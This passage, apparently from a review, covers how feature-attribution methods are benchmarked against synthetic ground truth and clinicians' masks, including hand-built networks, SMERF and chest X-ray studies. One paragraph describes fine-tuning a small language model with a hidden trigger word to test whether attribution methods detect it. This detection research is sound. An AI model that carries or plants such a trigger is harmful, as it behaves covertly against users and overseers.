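In their synthetic ground-truth framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the method of removing parts to other kinds of data. They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which leaves 47 species that differ in shape. They then convert each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre at up to 1,251 points. Removing a wing from the silhouette changes the corresponding stretch of the series.

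| Method | SIM on silhouettes | AUC on silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME had the lowest SIM and the highest AUC. On a silhouette, its superpixels separate the bird from the background almost automatically. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from altered copies of the input, used the same superpixels and had the second-highest AUC. A map that fills in the whole bird does well on AUC because many of the comparison pixels are background. SIM also depends on each part getting the right share of the attribution, and LIME got these shares wrong.

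The leading SIM scores are less impressive than they look. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation was 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.49 for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38. The method must therefore have scored near 1 on many images and near 0 on many others, yet its average AUC was no better than chance. Blank maps could explain this. If removing a part doesn't change the output, the ground truth may be blank, and a blank attribution map could then match it perfectly without ranking any pixel above another.

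RISE did best on the time series, with a SIM of 0.52 and an AUC of 0.71, ahead of LIME's 0.44 and 0.65. KernelSHAP's SIM was only 0.007. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect it scored so low because it treated every time step as an independent feature.

For tables, they use a much smaller intervention. Each of three features runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the ground truth is the change in output when one feature goes down by a single step:

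$$g_j=f(x)-f(x-0.01\,e_j)\approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

Here $e_j$ is a vector with a 1 for feature $j$ and 0 for the others. This avoids choosing a baseline and keeps the altered input within the range of the training data. But it also makes the ground truth almost a copy of the gradient, since SIM rescales both maps to sum to 1, which removes the factor of 0.01. The gradient method had a SIM of 0.98, followed by the rule-based method LORE at 0.78, Integrated Gradients at 0.64 and LIME at 0.56.

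An example shows how much depends on the definition. The network learns to tell whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

For the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.2), the sum is 0.61. The first feature contributes 81% of it, but the sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so this feature accounts for only 19% of the effect of the three small steps. If the network reproduces this sum, the gradient has a SIM of 0.99 against the one-step ground truth, while a map that correctly divides up the sum has a SIM of 0.38.

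The gradient's high score therefore results largely from how the ground truth is defined. Integrated Gradients and similar methods measure a feature's contribution compared with zero, so their low scores don't show that they misdescribe the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every kind of data, but part of the difference in scores comes from the change in definition, from removing an entire wing to lowering a number by a hundredth.

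### Networks with weights set by hand

DiFull guarantees that certain tiles have no influence, but it can't show which pixels matter within a tile. If researchers write the whole network themselves, they know the role of every pixel. An early example is SENECA, a 2021 set of generators by Riccardo Guidotti. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, including Guidotti, describe its classifiers as rule-based systems that need no training. These classifiers can test only explanation methods that rely on inputs and outputs, such as LIME. Akhavan Rahnama describes a variant, SENECA-RC, in which a formula generates data for training a separate model. The correct attribution is the slope of the formula at the nearest point on the model's decision boundary. Because the trained model may not follow the formula, an attribution that looks wrong could again be due to the model rather than the explanation method.

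*AttributionLab* uses a hand-written convolutional network with 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. Its task is to find the colour that covers the most pixels among several patches on a uniform background. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and compares the counts. To recognise a colour value such as 5, it combines two units. One switches on for whole numbers above 4 and the other for whole numbers above 5:

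$$I_5(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>4}(x)-I_{>5}(x)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For $x=5$, the units give 1 and 0, so the result is 1. For $x=7$, both give 1, so the result is 0. A pixel counts towards a colour only if its red, green and blue values all match. Every pixel in the patches therefore counts equally for its own colour and against the others.

An attribution method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5. This score combines the share of attribution that falls on the correct pixels with the share of those pixels that the method finds.

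| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, which adapts SHAP to neural networks | if the evaluator ignores signs | if positive and negative attribution count separately |
| LIME | with superpixels from the programs SAM or Quickshift | with superpixels from a third program, Felzenszwalb |
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | with the true background colour as the baseline | with black as the baseline |
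| Grad-CAM and two methods based on masking | for positive contributions, with a blurred mask | not designed to show negative contributions |

One failure shows that a method, with those settings, isn't faithful for every network of this kind, but passing proves much less. The network's design could also affect gradients. The detector's output rises from 0 at $x=4$ to 1 at $x=5$ and falls back to 0 at $x=6$. Every correctly coloured pixel sits exactly on this peak, where the slope is undefined and the software has to assign a value. Trained networks seldom have so many pixels at such a point.

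The researchers also used the network to test deletion-type scores. They added channels that respond to unfamiliar colours and disrupt the count, to mimic how an out-of-distribution input might disrupt a trained network. They then ranked attribution methods by each score and compared that ranking with the one based on the known answer. For Insertion, which adds pixels in order of importance and tracks the output, the rank correlation was 0.42 without the disruptive channels and 0.02 with them. For Deletion, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Even without the disruptive channels, then, the scores agreed only moderately with the known answer.

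Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a convolutional network whose layers perform logical operations. The network assembles small patterns into larger ones, called concepts, and checks where these appear in a 3 × 3 grid. One class requires a concept at exactly one of two positions, and another requires it to be absent from four positions. To find the ground truth, the researchers traced influence back from the class score. An AND operation passes its full influence to each input, while an OR operation divides it among the active inputs.

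Integrated Gradients generally did best of 14 methods, with a mass accuracy of 0.93, followed by Gradient × Input with 0.85. The plain gradient scored 0.54, LIME 0.06 and Grad-CAM 0.05. But where a concept supports the class, the last step in computing the ground truth multiplies the influence by the pixel's value. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also multiply by the pixel's value, so part of their lead comes from how the ground truth is computed, much like the gradient's lead in the tabular test.

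The failures that the methods share are more informative. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a concept, including copies at positions that the later layers ignore. No method fully explained that an image belonged to a class because a concept was missing. Many methods pass nothing back through a unit that is switched off, even if the unit being off decided the prediction. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) extends the approach to a hand-built vision transformer and reports both problems, along with incorrect explanations of non-linear relationships.

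*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs small hand-built networks with data that isolates one kind of behaviour at a time, much as a unit test checks a single function of a program. For a network that computes AND or OR, it divides the credit equally among the inputs responsible for the result. This equal split is a choice, because the weights alone don't determine how to share the credit. The table shows how four rules assign credit when two inputs are active and the output goes from 0 to 1.

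| Rule | OR (either input is enough) | AND (both are needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one part, as in *FunnyBirds* | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Brandt and colleagues (2023) | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

For other behaviours, Lee and colleagues set features to zero in a fixed order, and the order can change the result. Suppose a credit score equals a client's salary if the client is young (coded as 0) and three times the salary if the client is old (coded as 1). An old client with a salary of 1 has a score of 3. Setting the salary to zero first lowers the score to 0, and changing the age then makes no difference. The ground truth is therefore 3 for the salary and 0 for the age, although the age tripled the score. The exact Shapley values are 2 and 1, so a method that computed them perfectly would lose marks.

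### From hand-built to trained networks

A hand-built network can expose a programming error in an attribution method, because the network itself can be ruled out as the cause. In one XAI-Units test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class and so have no effect on the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, should give these features no attribution, but the version in the popular library Captum had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. The error was zero with the step where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended it.

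It is less clear whether the rankings hold for trained networks. *AttributionLab* shows only example maps from a network trained on ImageNet, for which the correct attributions are unknown. Lee and colleagues made a direct comparison by training ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Network | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value sampling | Gradient × Input |
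|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature cancels another | hand-built | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.175 |
| | trained | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.108 |
| One feature changes another's weight | hand-built | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| | trained | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| A value of zero has a meaning | hand-built | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| | trained | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.953 |

On the hand-built networks, Shapley value sampling clearly beats Integrated Gradients in the first test and loses to it in the second. On the trained networks, both gaps shrink to less than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues think that cancellation in their hand-built network pushes the gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many units, so some of the signal gets through. If so, the poor result for Integrated Gradients is due more to how they wired the network than to the method.

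The trained networks didn't reproduce the intended formulas exactly, and their errors were considerable in the first and third tests. It is therefore again unclear whether a higher attribution error comes from the network or the attribution method.

In the third test, Lee and colleagues want methods to give attribution to a zero that matters, such as a patient's heart rate of 0. But their ground truth is the change in output when they set the feature to zero. If the feature is already zero, the output doesn't change, so the correct attribution is zero. A method with a zero baseline can therefore get a perfect score without giving that feature any attribution.

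### Training a network to follow a known rule

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) still train the network but control what it learns. In their benchmark, SMERF, small black images contain up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. This gives twelve combinations. They label the combinations by a rule, train a network on them and test it on new images of every combination the rule covers. Since some combinations differ in only one object, near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects determine the prediction.

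Two of the seven rules are simple and depend on a single object, for example on whether the large box is present. The other five are complex. One sets the label to 1 only if both boxes are present. Another makes the label depend on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't.

A map succeeds if more than half of its attribution falls on the relevant objects. With simple rules, most methods met this criterion on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation didn't. The more objects an image contained, the more attribution went to irrelevant ones, even though the rule was the same.

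With complex rules, the average fell for every method. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just passed, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. Only one method, a version of LRP, succeeded on every combination of objects for a complex rule, and only for the rule about both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user who didn't know the rule couldn't have worked it out from the maps. Kim and colleagues found similar declines with two larger networks. Adversarial training helped the gradient with simple rules but didn't prevent the decline with complex ones.

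The black background probably inflated some methods' scores. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients can't attribute anything to black pixels, just as it ignored the grey surface in CLEVR-XAI. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below the threshold, even with simple rules.

Their check of the network's reasoning is stronger than a single accuracy figure, but it tests only whether the predicted label changes. If adding a letter raises the network's confidence from 95% to 99%, the label stays the same and the check counts the letter as irrelevant, yet a faithful map of the score should give it some attribution. The check also works at the level of whole objects, so it can't show whether the network uses an entire box or just its corners.

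Lee and colleagues apply a similar idea to a small language model. They fine-tuned it to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle", and to answer normally otherwise. They scored each attribution method by dividing the attribution on the trigger word by the positive attribution on the other words. In a version tuned especially hard to obey the trigger, deleting one word at a time scored 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. The deletion method had an advantage because the training had made the presence of this one word decisive. In a milder version, which kept more of the model's other abilities, the best score was 0.08. The low scores could mean either that the methods missed the trigger or that the model was also using the rest of the prompt.

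## When the mask itself is uncertain

We know which pixels a hand-built network uses, but for a network trained on real images, a mask is only a guess. The mask can be too large, too small or displaced, or it can surround an object that the network ignores. Any of these errors can lower the score of a perfectly faithful map, so a low score may be due to the mask, the method or the network.

### A correct map scored against wrong masks

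Suppose a network uses every pixel of a 10 × 10 object equally and nothing else in a 100 × 100 image. The correct map has the same positive value on all 100 pixels of the object and zero elsewhere. A competing method produces a uniform 20 × 20 square centred on the object. The table shows the scores of both maps against six masks.

| Mask | Correct map: mass accuracy | Correct map: IoU | Correct map: AUC | Blob: mass accuracy | Blob: IoU | Blob: AUC |
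|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Enclosing 20 × 20 box | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 5 part of the object | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Outline shifted 5 pixels right | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Outline shifted 5 pixels right and 5 down | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Outline of another object, far away | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

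When the mask is the enclosing box, the two maps no longer differ in mass accuracy, and the blob scores higher on IoU and AUC. Evaluators often use boxes because they are quick to draw, but few objects fill their boxes. Even a circle fills only 79% of its box, so a faithful map of a round object can't have an IoU above 0.79.

If the mask is too small, the correct map loses three quarters of its mass accuracy because the network uses pixels that the evaluator left out. AUC hardly changes, since only 75 of the 9,975 pixels outside the mask are mislabeled as background.

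If the mask is $d$ pixels too far to one side, a correct map of an object $w$ pixels wide has a mass accuracy of $1-d/w$. A 5-pixel shift therefore halves the score for an object 10 pixels wide but lowers it by only 5% for one 100 pixels wide. The sideways shift in the table leaves the rankings by mass accuracy and IoU unchanged but reverses the ranking by AUC. The correct map would still score 0.96 by earth mover's distance on the scale that Clark and colleagues use.

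Averaging over many images doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the mask is 5 pixels too far left in a third of the images, 5 pixels too far right in another third, and correct in the rest. The correct map's average AUC is 0.83, while the blob's stays at 0.98. Errors in either direction lower the correct map's AUC but not the blob's, so more data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

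More generally, let $U$ be the region that the network uses and $R$ the mask. A correct map that is even over $U$ has

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{|U\cap R|}{|U|},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|U\cap R|}{|U\cup R|}$$

The correct mass accuracy for the sideways shift is therefore 0.5. A method that scored 0.8 would have moved attribution away from pixels that the network uses.

The formulas also apply to a network that uses only part of an object. If it recognises cows by their heads, a perfect outline of the cow is too large a mask, just as the box is. When the head takes up a quarter of the cow, a faithful map has a mass accuracy of 1 but an IoU of 0.25, while a map of the whole cow scores 1 on both. Trimming every mask to the head wouldn't solve this, because the network may rely on the legs in photographs where the head is hidden.

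The last row of the table is the most damaging case, and context often causes it. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to detect the cross, so a faithful map scores 0 against an outline of the tumour, while a map that wrongly highlights the tumour scores 1. If a network instead draws 60% of its evidence from the tumour and 40% from the cross, a faithful map has a mass accuracy of 0.6.

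### Masks drawn by clinicians

Medical images have no planted region, so clinicians have to outline the disease. They can disagree about where a lesion ends even when they agree that it is there. If one draws a 10 × 10 pixel square and another adds a margin of 2 pixels on every side, the IoU between their masks is only 0.51.

*CheXseg* (2021) gives an idea of how large the disagreement can be. It trained a model to outline findings in chest X-rays, then compared the model's outlines and radiologists' outlines with a reference set. The model's IoU was 156% higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), 70% higher for airspace opacity and 30% higher for fluid around the lungs. The radiologists did better on the remaining findings. Since no IoU can exceed 1, the radiologists' IoU for atelectasis was at most 1/2.56, or 0.39. An attribution map with an IoU of 0.39 would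 look poor against a standard of 1, but it would match the reference at least as well as the radiologists did.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured attribution maps against radiologists. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings in the Stanford images, they had both a reference outline and a point that separate radiologists had marked as most representative of the finding.

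The radiologists' point fell inside the outline for 88.8% of the findings. The highest pixel of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it for 57.5% with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. A target of 88.8% is more realistic than 100% because it allows for disagreement between people. But the radiologists were looking for the disease, and a map has to show what the network used, so the gap could come from either the network or Grad-CAM. For the transformer, there is some evidence against Grad-CAM, because how strongly Grad-CAM's maps concentrated on the chest was only weakly related to the results from LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other.

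The hit rate also depended on the finding. For the convolutional network, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the American hospital and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. The heart is a large target near the middle of the picture, which probably explains part of this difference. The American and Vietnamese masks were boxes, while the Stanford ones were outlines, so hit rates from different hospitals aren't directly comparable.

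Some of these masks also marked disease that the network had failed to detect, which a faithful map need not highlight. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only findings that the convolutional network had reported, its hit rate at Stanford rose from 54.1% to 68.7%. The transformer's fell from 36.8% to 15.1%, which again suggests that Grad-CAM is poorly suited to it.

Chapagai and colleagues mainly asked whether a map can warn of a wrong diagnosis. To test this, they used a deliberately oversized mask covering the whole chest region, which they derived from automatic outlines of the lungs and heart and then widened. On average, the mask contained 96% to 99% of each area that radiologists had marked. Their score, enrichment, is mass accuracy divided by its chance level, so a uniform map scores 1. Without the division, a hospital that frames the chest more tightly would get higher scores for the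 same behaviour.

Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and hospital, but the maps for wrong findings were usually as well placed as those for correct ones. For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong findings. At the training hospital, a randomly chosen correct finding had higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one only 48% of the time, but higher network confidence 65% of the time. In Hanoi, the figures were 62% for enrichment and 69% for confidence. Much of the difference between the hospitals came from which findings the network reported and how often each was wrong.

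Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that looks like disease to the network, and the map highlights it. A well-placed map is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct, even if the map is faithful. Some of the supposed false alarms at the training hospital were probably real findings, because its labels came from the text of radiology reports and contain errors.

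Radiologists' gaze is another possible reference. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays. On one score that corrects for the places where people look in most images, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze almost as closely as the radiologists matched one another. But radiologists also look at healthy tissue to rule out disease, so a gaze map includes areas that had no part in a positive finding. The researchers also compared the maps without regard to which finding each was meant to explain. Their result shows that Grad-CAM can resemble human attention, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

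### When the mask and the deletion test disagree

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* measured how much attribution falls outside clinicians' masks when Integrated Gradients uses different baselines. The data were chest X-rays, brain scans and manometry recordings, which show pressure along the oesophagus as an image. In manometry, low values may be a sign of disease, so a black baseline can hide it.

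The paper instead uses a counterfactual baseline, a generated version of the same image without the disease. This raised mass accuracy from 0.15 to 0.28 on manometry, from 0.08 to 0.15 on chest X-rays and from 0.35 to 0.40 on brain scans. Even with the best baseline, most of the attribution lay outside the masks.

A higher score here doesn't necessarily mean a more complete explanation. A perfect counterfactual would differ from the original only in the diseased area, so Integrated Gradients could not assign attribution anywhere else, even if the classifier also relied on a mark in the corner. The map would correctly explain the difference between the sick and healthy versions but hide the classifier's use of context they share. However, the generated counterfactuals were far from perfect, with between 87% and 97% of the pixel differences from the originals lying outside the masks. Integrated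 Gradients reduced this share considerably by weighting the differences with the classifier's gradients, so the improvement can't come from the baseline alone.

The researchers also built a map that would be correct if the masks were. They took the map from the black baseline and set everything outside the mask to zero, which gives it a mass accuracy of 1. They then replaced pixels in order of attribution and tracked the classifier's confidence. Confidence should have fallen quickly, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. Either the classifier was using information outside the masks, or replacing pixels distorted the images so much that the order of replacement hardly mattered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers decided not to treat deletion tests as a measure of medically meaningful attribution.

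That decision is reasonable if the aim is to draw a doctor's attention to the disease. But if the classifier uses context, the deletion tests found a real fault in the masks, and the higher mass accuracies include credit maps receive for leaving that context out.

### Photographs with a known edit

The mask for an edited photograph seems more certain than a clinician's outline, because the editor specifies which region to change. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used 368 such edits to study a network that detects AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. In each edit, an image generator had added an object or repainted a region, and the mask marked the region the generator was supposed to change.

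The generators sometimes changed pixels outside the mask. Kuturin and colleagues compared each edited photograph with its original and measured how much of the changed area lay outside the mask. The median was 0.19% for one generator, 1.14% for another and 34.5% for a third. In a typical image from the third generator, a map that marked every changed pixel equally would therefore have a mass accuracy of about 0.66. In 37 of the 368 edits, more than half of the change lay outside the mask.

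Even if we knew exactly which pixels changed, we wouldn't know which ones the detector uses. Kuturin and colleagues therefore scored maps on 200 of the edited photographs both by their overlap with the mask and by a deletion test, which blurs regions in order of attribution and averages the drop in the detector's output. The table gives the results for four methods and three controls that don't use the detector. Attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, and the region ensemble is the researchers' own combination of maps based on superpixels. Average precision measures how well a map ranks masked pixels above the others, and a random map scores about the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

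| Map | Deletion test: gain over random | Mass accuracy | Average precision | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.287 | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.195 | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.207 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.037 (may be zero) | 0.216 | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge filter | 0.015 (may be zero) | 0.252 | 0.380 | 0.650 |
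| Random | 0 | 0.168 | 0.170 | 0.075 |

The edge filter scored highest in the pointing game and had a higher mass accuracy than three of the four methods, although it uses no information about the detector. Integrated Gradients had almost the same average precision as the random map, yet blurring the regions it highlighted clearly affected the detector. An evaluator relying only on the masks would have preferred the edge filter to Integrated Gradients.

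One likely reason is that traces of image generation are spread across the picture rather than confined to an object. In an extreme example, an earlier version of the detector separated real from generated photographs with an average precision of 0.9999, but this fell to 0.7254 when Kuturin and colleagues saved the generated photographs in the same file format as the real ones. The detector had largely been recognising the file format, which leaves traces all over an image, so an object's outline could not have marked what the detector used.

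A mask around the edit also makes sense only if the detector reacts to the edit. The version in the table recognised only 75 of the 200 photographs as fake. Kuturin and colleagues report the region ensemble's average precision as 0.466 over all valid maps and as 0.200 when every photograph the detector missed counts as zero. The lower figure measures the detector and the map together, as a moderator would use them, so it is a poor measure of the attribution method alone. With another version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no method beat the random map in the deletion test.

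### Scores that allow for mask error

An evaluator who is unsure where the boundary lies can score each map against several masks and report the range, as CLEVR-XAI does for the question of which objects count. Two masks can be enough for mass accuracy, because if the true region contains an inner mask and lies within an outer one, the true mass accuracy must fall between their scores. This doesn't hold for IoU, which can be highest for a mask in between.

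The two masks can also show whether a comparison is safe. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the shares of attribution that two maps give to pixel $i$, and call the area between the masks the band. Whatever the true region is, the first map's lead in mass accuracy is at least

$$\sum_{i\in\text{inner}}(a_i-b_i)+\sum_{i\in\text{band}}\min(0,\,a_i-b_i)$$

Suppose the 10 × 10 object has an inner mask of 8 × 8 pixels and an outer mask of 12 × 12. The correct map gives each pixel of the object a share of 0.01, and the blob gives each of its 400 pixels 0.0025. The inner mask contributes 64 × 0.0075, or 0.48, to the correct map's lead. In the band between the masks, 44 pixels lie outside the object, and each can reduce the lead by 0.0025, or 0.11 in total. The correct map leads by at least 0.37 for every mask in this range. If the outer mask grows to 20 × 20, the bound drops to −0.27, and the blob scores higher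 under some masks.

When several people have outlined the same region, the evaluator can keep all their outlines in a soft mask, which gives each pixel the share of annotators who included it. The mass accuracy against a soft mask is

$$\sum_i a_i q_i$$

where $q_i$ is that share. It equals the average of the map's scores against the individual outlines. If three clinicians draw concentric squares 8, 10 and 14 pixels wide, the correct map of the 10 × 10 object scores 0.64, 1 and 1, for a soft score of 0.88. A map of only the innermost square scores 1, so soft masks favour maps that stay where everyone agrees.

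A consensus outline is simpler but discards the disagreement. *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* uses STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their outlines by that estimate. In one X-ray, the attribution map matched the consensus outline in the right lung but also highlighted a few spots in the left. The paper treats these spots as a sign that the network is highly sensitive, and suggests that they could prompt a radiologist to look again. They could also be errors of the attribution method, and the consensus outline can't show which explanation is right. More annotators wouldn't help with the X-rays marked by a cross either, since all of them would outline the tumour.

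A tolerance band around the mask is meant to allow for errors in its position. Widening the shifted 10 × 10 mask by 5 pixels on every side raises the correct map's mass accuracy from 0.5 to 1. But it also raises the blob's from 0.25 to 0.75 and lowers the correct map's AUC from 0.75 to 0.63, because the mask is now too large. Leaving the band out of the scoring avoids this, but the band has to be narrow, because removing 5 pixels on both sides of the boundary would leave nothing of a 10 × 10 region. In either case, evaluators should set the width from the known size of the position errors before they see any scores, since a wider band can favour coarse maps.

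Correcting for chance adjusts only for the size of the mask. When scored against the enclosing box, the correct map and the blob both still have a mass accuracy of 1 after rescaling, so the corrected score can't distinguish them. The correction also doesn't help with displaced masks or context.

### Checking whether the network uses the region

Only an intervention can show whether the mask is around the right thing. The evaluator changes the masked region while leaving everything else alone, then changes the surroundings while leaving the region alone, and records the network's output each time. The results determine what a high or low mass accuracy means:

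| What changes the output | High mass accuracy | Low mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the region | The map points to the right area | The method has misplaced attribution |
| Only the surroundings | The map is wrong | The map may be right |
| Both | The map may be leaving out context | Some attribution outside the mask is correct, but perhaps not this much |
| Neither on its own | The map may be right, if either is enough for the network | The map may be right for the same reason |

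Without the intervention, the score shows only how well the map and the mask agree. Even in the best case, the top left cell, a high score doesn't establish which pixels within the region matter. To find out whether the mask is too large, the evaluator can repeat the test with smaller and smaller regions until the output no longer responds as before.

The result also depends on what replaces the original pixels. Kuturin and colleagues used blur in their main tests. When they switched to the average colour on the earlier detector, the advantage of their superpixel methods over random maps changed sign. An evaluator should therefore try at least two replacements and be wary of a mask that passes with only one.

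Healthy tissue is a more natural replacement for a lesion than blur or a flat colour, and a generated counterfactual can supply it. The evaluator should paste in only the part inside the mask. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* reports that most of the difference between the original and generated images lay outside the lesion, so swapping the entire image would also change the surroundings.

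## Whether different tests favour the same methods

Published tests of attribution methods often favour different methods. On CLEVR-XAI, LRP ranked first of eleven methods and Grad-CAM ranked last, but Grad-CAM ranked first of six on mosaics of photographs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed sixteen synthetic designs for images, compared the winning methods, and found no consensus on which method is most faithful.

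### Few methods have faced the same tests

The review covers 32 explanation methods. Testing all of them in every design would have produced 512 results, but there are only 126, about a quarter. Nine methods appear in seven or more designs, and thirteen appear in just one. Any comparison across the designs therefore relies on about nine methods.

Grad-CAM and LRP have both faced enough tests to compare:

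| Test | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, simple questions (mass accuracy) | last of 11 | first |
| Shapes on a striped background (EMD) | sixth of 13 | second |
| Shapes on a striped background (SIM) | second | first |
| Mosaics of photographs (Focus) | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.60 to 0.97 |
| Mosaics with disconnected tiles (DiFull) | highlights tiles without influence | almost perfect |
| Letters and boxes with complex rules (SMERF) | worse than LRP | only just passes |

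LRP also fails in some tests, though it looks like the safer choice here. In BlockMNIST it sometimes highlighted only the uninformative block, and in the 8 × 8 images with a distractor it favoured the suppressor over part of the signal. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast score of the map-producing methods on photographs with pasted objects.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see a partial consensus in that some methods never come out best, and they suspect that these methods are unreliable. Never coming out best is weak evidence of unreliability, because each design tests about eight methods on average. If every design tested eight equally good methods, a method tested in seven designs would have a 39% chance of never coming out best, and a method tested in only one would have an 88% chance.

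They also expected networks that are explainable by design to beat methods applied to ordinary networks after training, but this was not the case on the mosaics of Fresz and colleagues. The review attributes this to the accuracy that such a test requires of the network. The choice of score may also be a reason, because B-cos did well on precision but had a specificity near zero.

The causes of the conflict are hard to separate because the designs differ in several ways at once. In the review's classification, every design that places elements at random uses drawn, rendered or pasted elements, while all five designs that work with a user's own images arrange them in a fixed grid. When Grad-CAM does well on mosaics of photographs, the reason could be the photographs, the grid or the size of the tiles.

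### Definitions and scores

The results conflict partly because the benchmarks define a correct explanation differently. In several tests, the best-scoring method computes nearly the same quantity as the ground truth, as with SHAPR on conditional Shapley values and the gradient on tabular data. Those scores are little evidence of how the methods would perform under another definition.

Differences in how the tests define correct attribution can't explain why Grad-CAM ranks last on CLEVR-XAI and first on the Focus mosaics, though. Both tests measure the share of attribution that falls in a region the designer has chosen.

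Integrated Gradients shows a similar reversal between two kinds of mosaic. Mariotti and colleagues found it the best method overall on mosaics of sentences, but Fresz and colleagues describe its results on mosaics of photographs as mostly random. The sentence score and the accuracy that Fresz and colleagues compute from their four totals both measure the share of attribution with the correct sign, except that the sentence score also corrects for sentence length. The difference must therefore come mainly from the networks, the inputs or the method's settings.

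The synthetic ground-truth framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applies both SIM and KL to the same maps and ground truth, which isolates the effect of the score. The five methods tested on time series rank in the same order under both scores, as do the six tested on tables. On bird silhouettes, however, LIME is last by SIM and first by KL. LIME tends to fill in the whole bird, so it seldom gives zero importance to a part that matters, which is the error that KL penalises most.

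The form of the mask also affects the scores. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) made four masks from each object: its full area, its boundary, the box around it and a small marker at its centre. They scored Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the gradient against all four, using both continuous and thresholded maps. With continuous maps, Grad-CAM's compact blobs suited boxes and IoU. Thresholding shifted the results towards the small marker and the pointing game, especially for Integrated Gradients and the gradient.

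The best mask for a method often changed with the threshold. It changed for one of the four methods on flat synthetic shapes, two on three-dimensional shapes, one on brain scans and three on chest CT scans. If an evaluator reports only one combination of mask and threshold, the result depends partly on that choice.

Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the score to the kind of map, using overlap scores for compact maps and point-based or mass-based scores for diffuse ones. This may help describe what a map looks like, but in a comparison between methods, each method would be scored on the test that suits it best. Karagoz and colleagues do warn that a high score for agreement with a mask doesn't establish that the map is faithful.

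### Networks and settings

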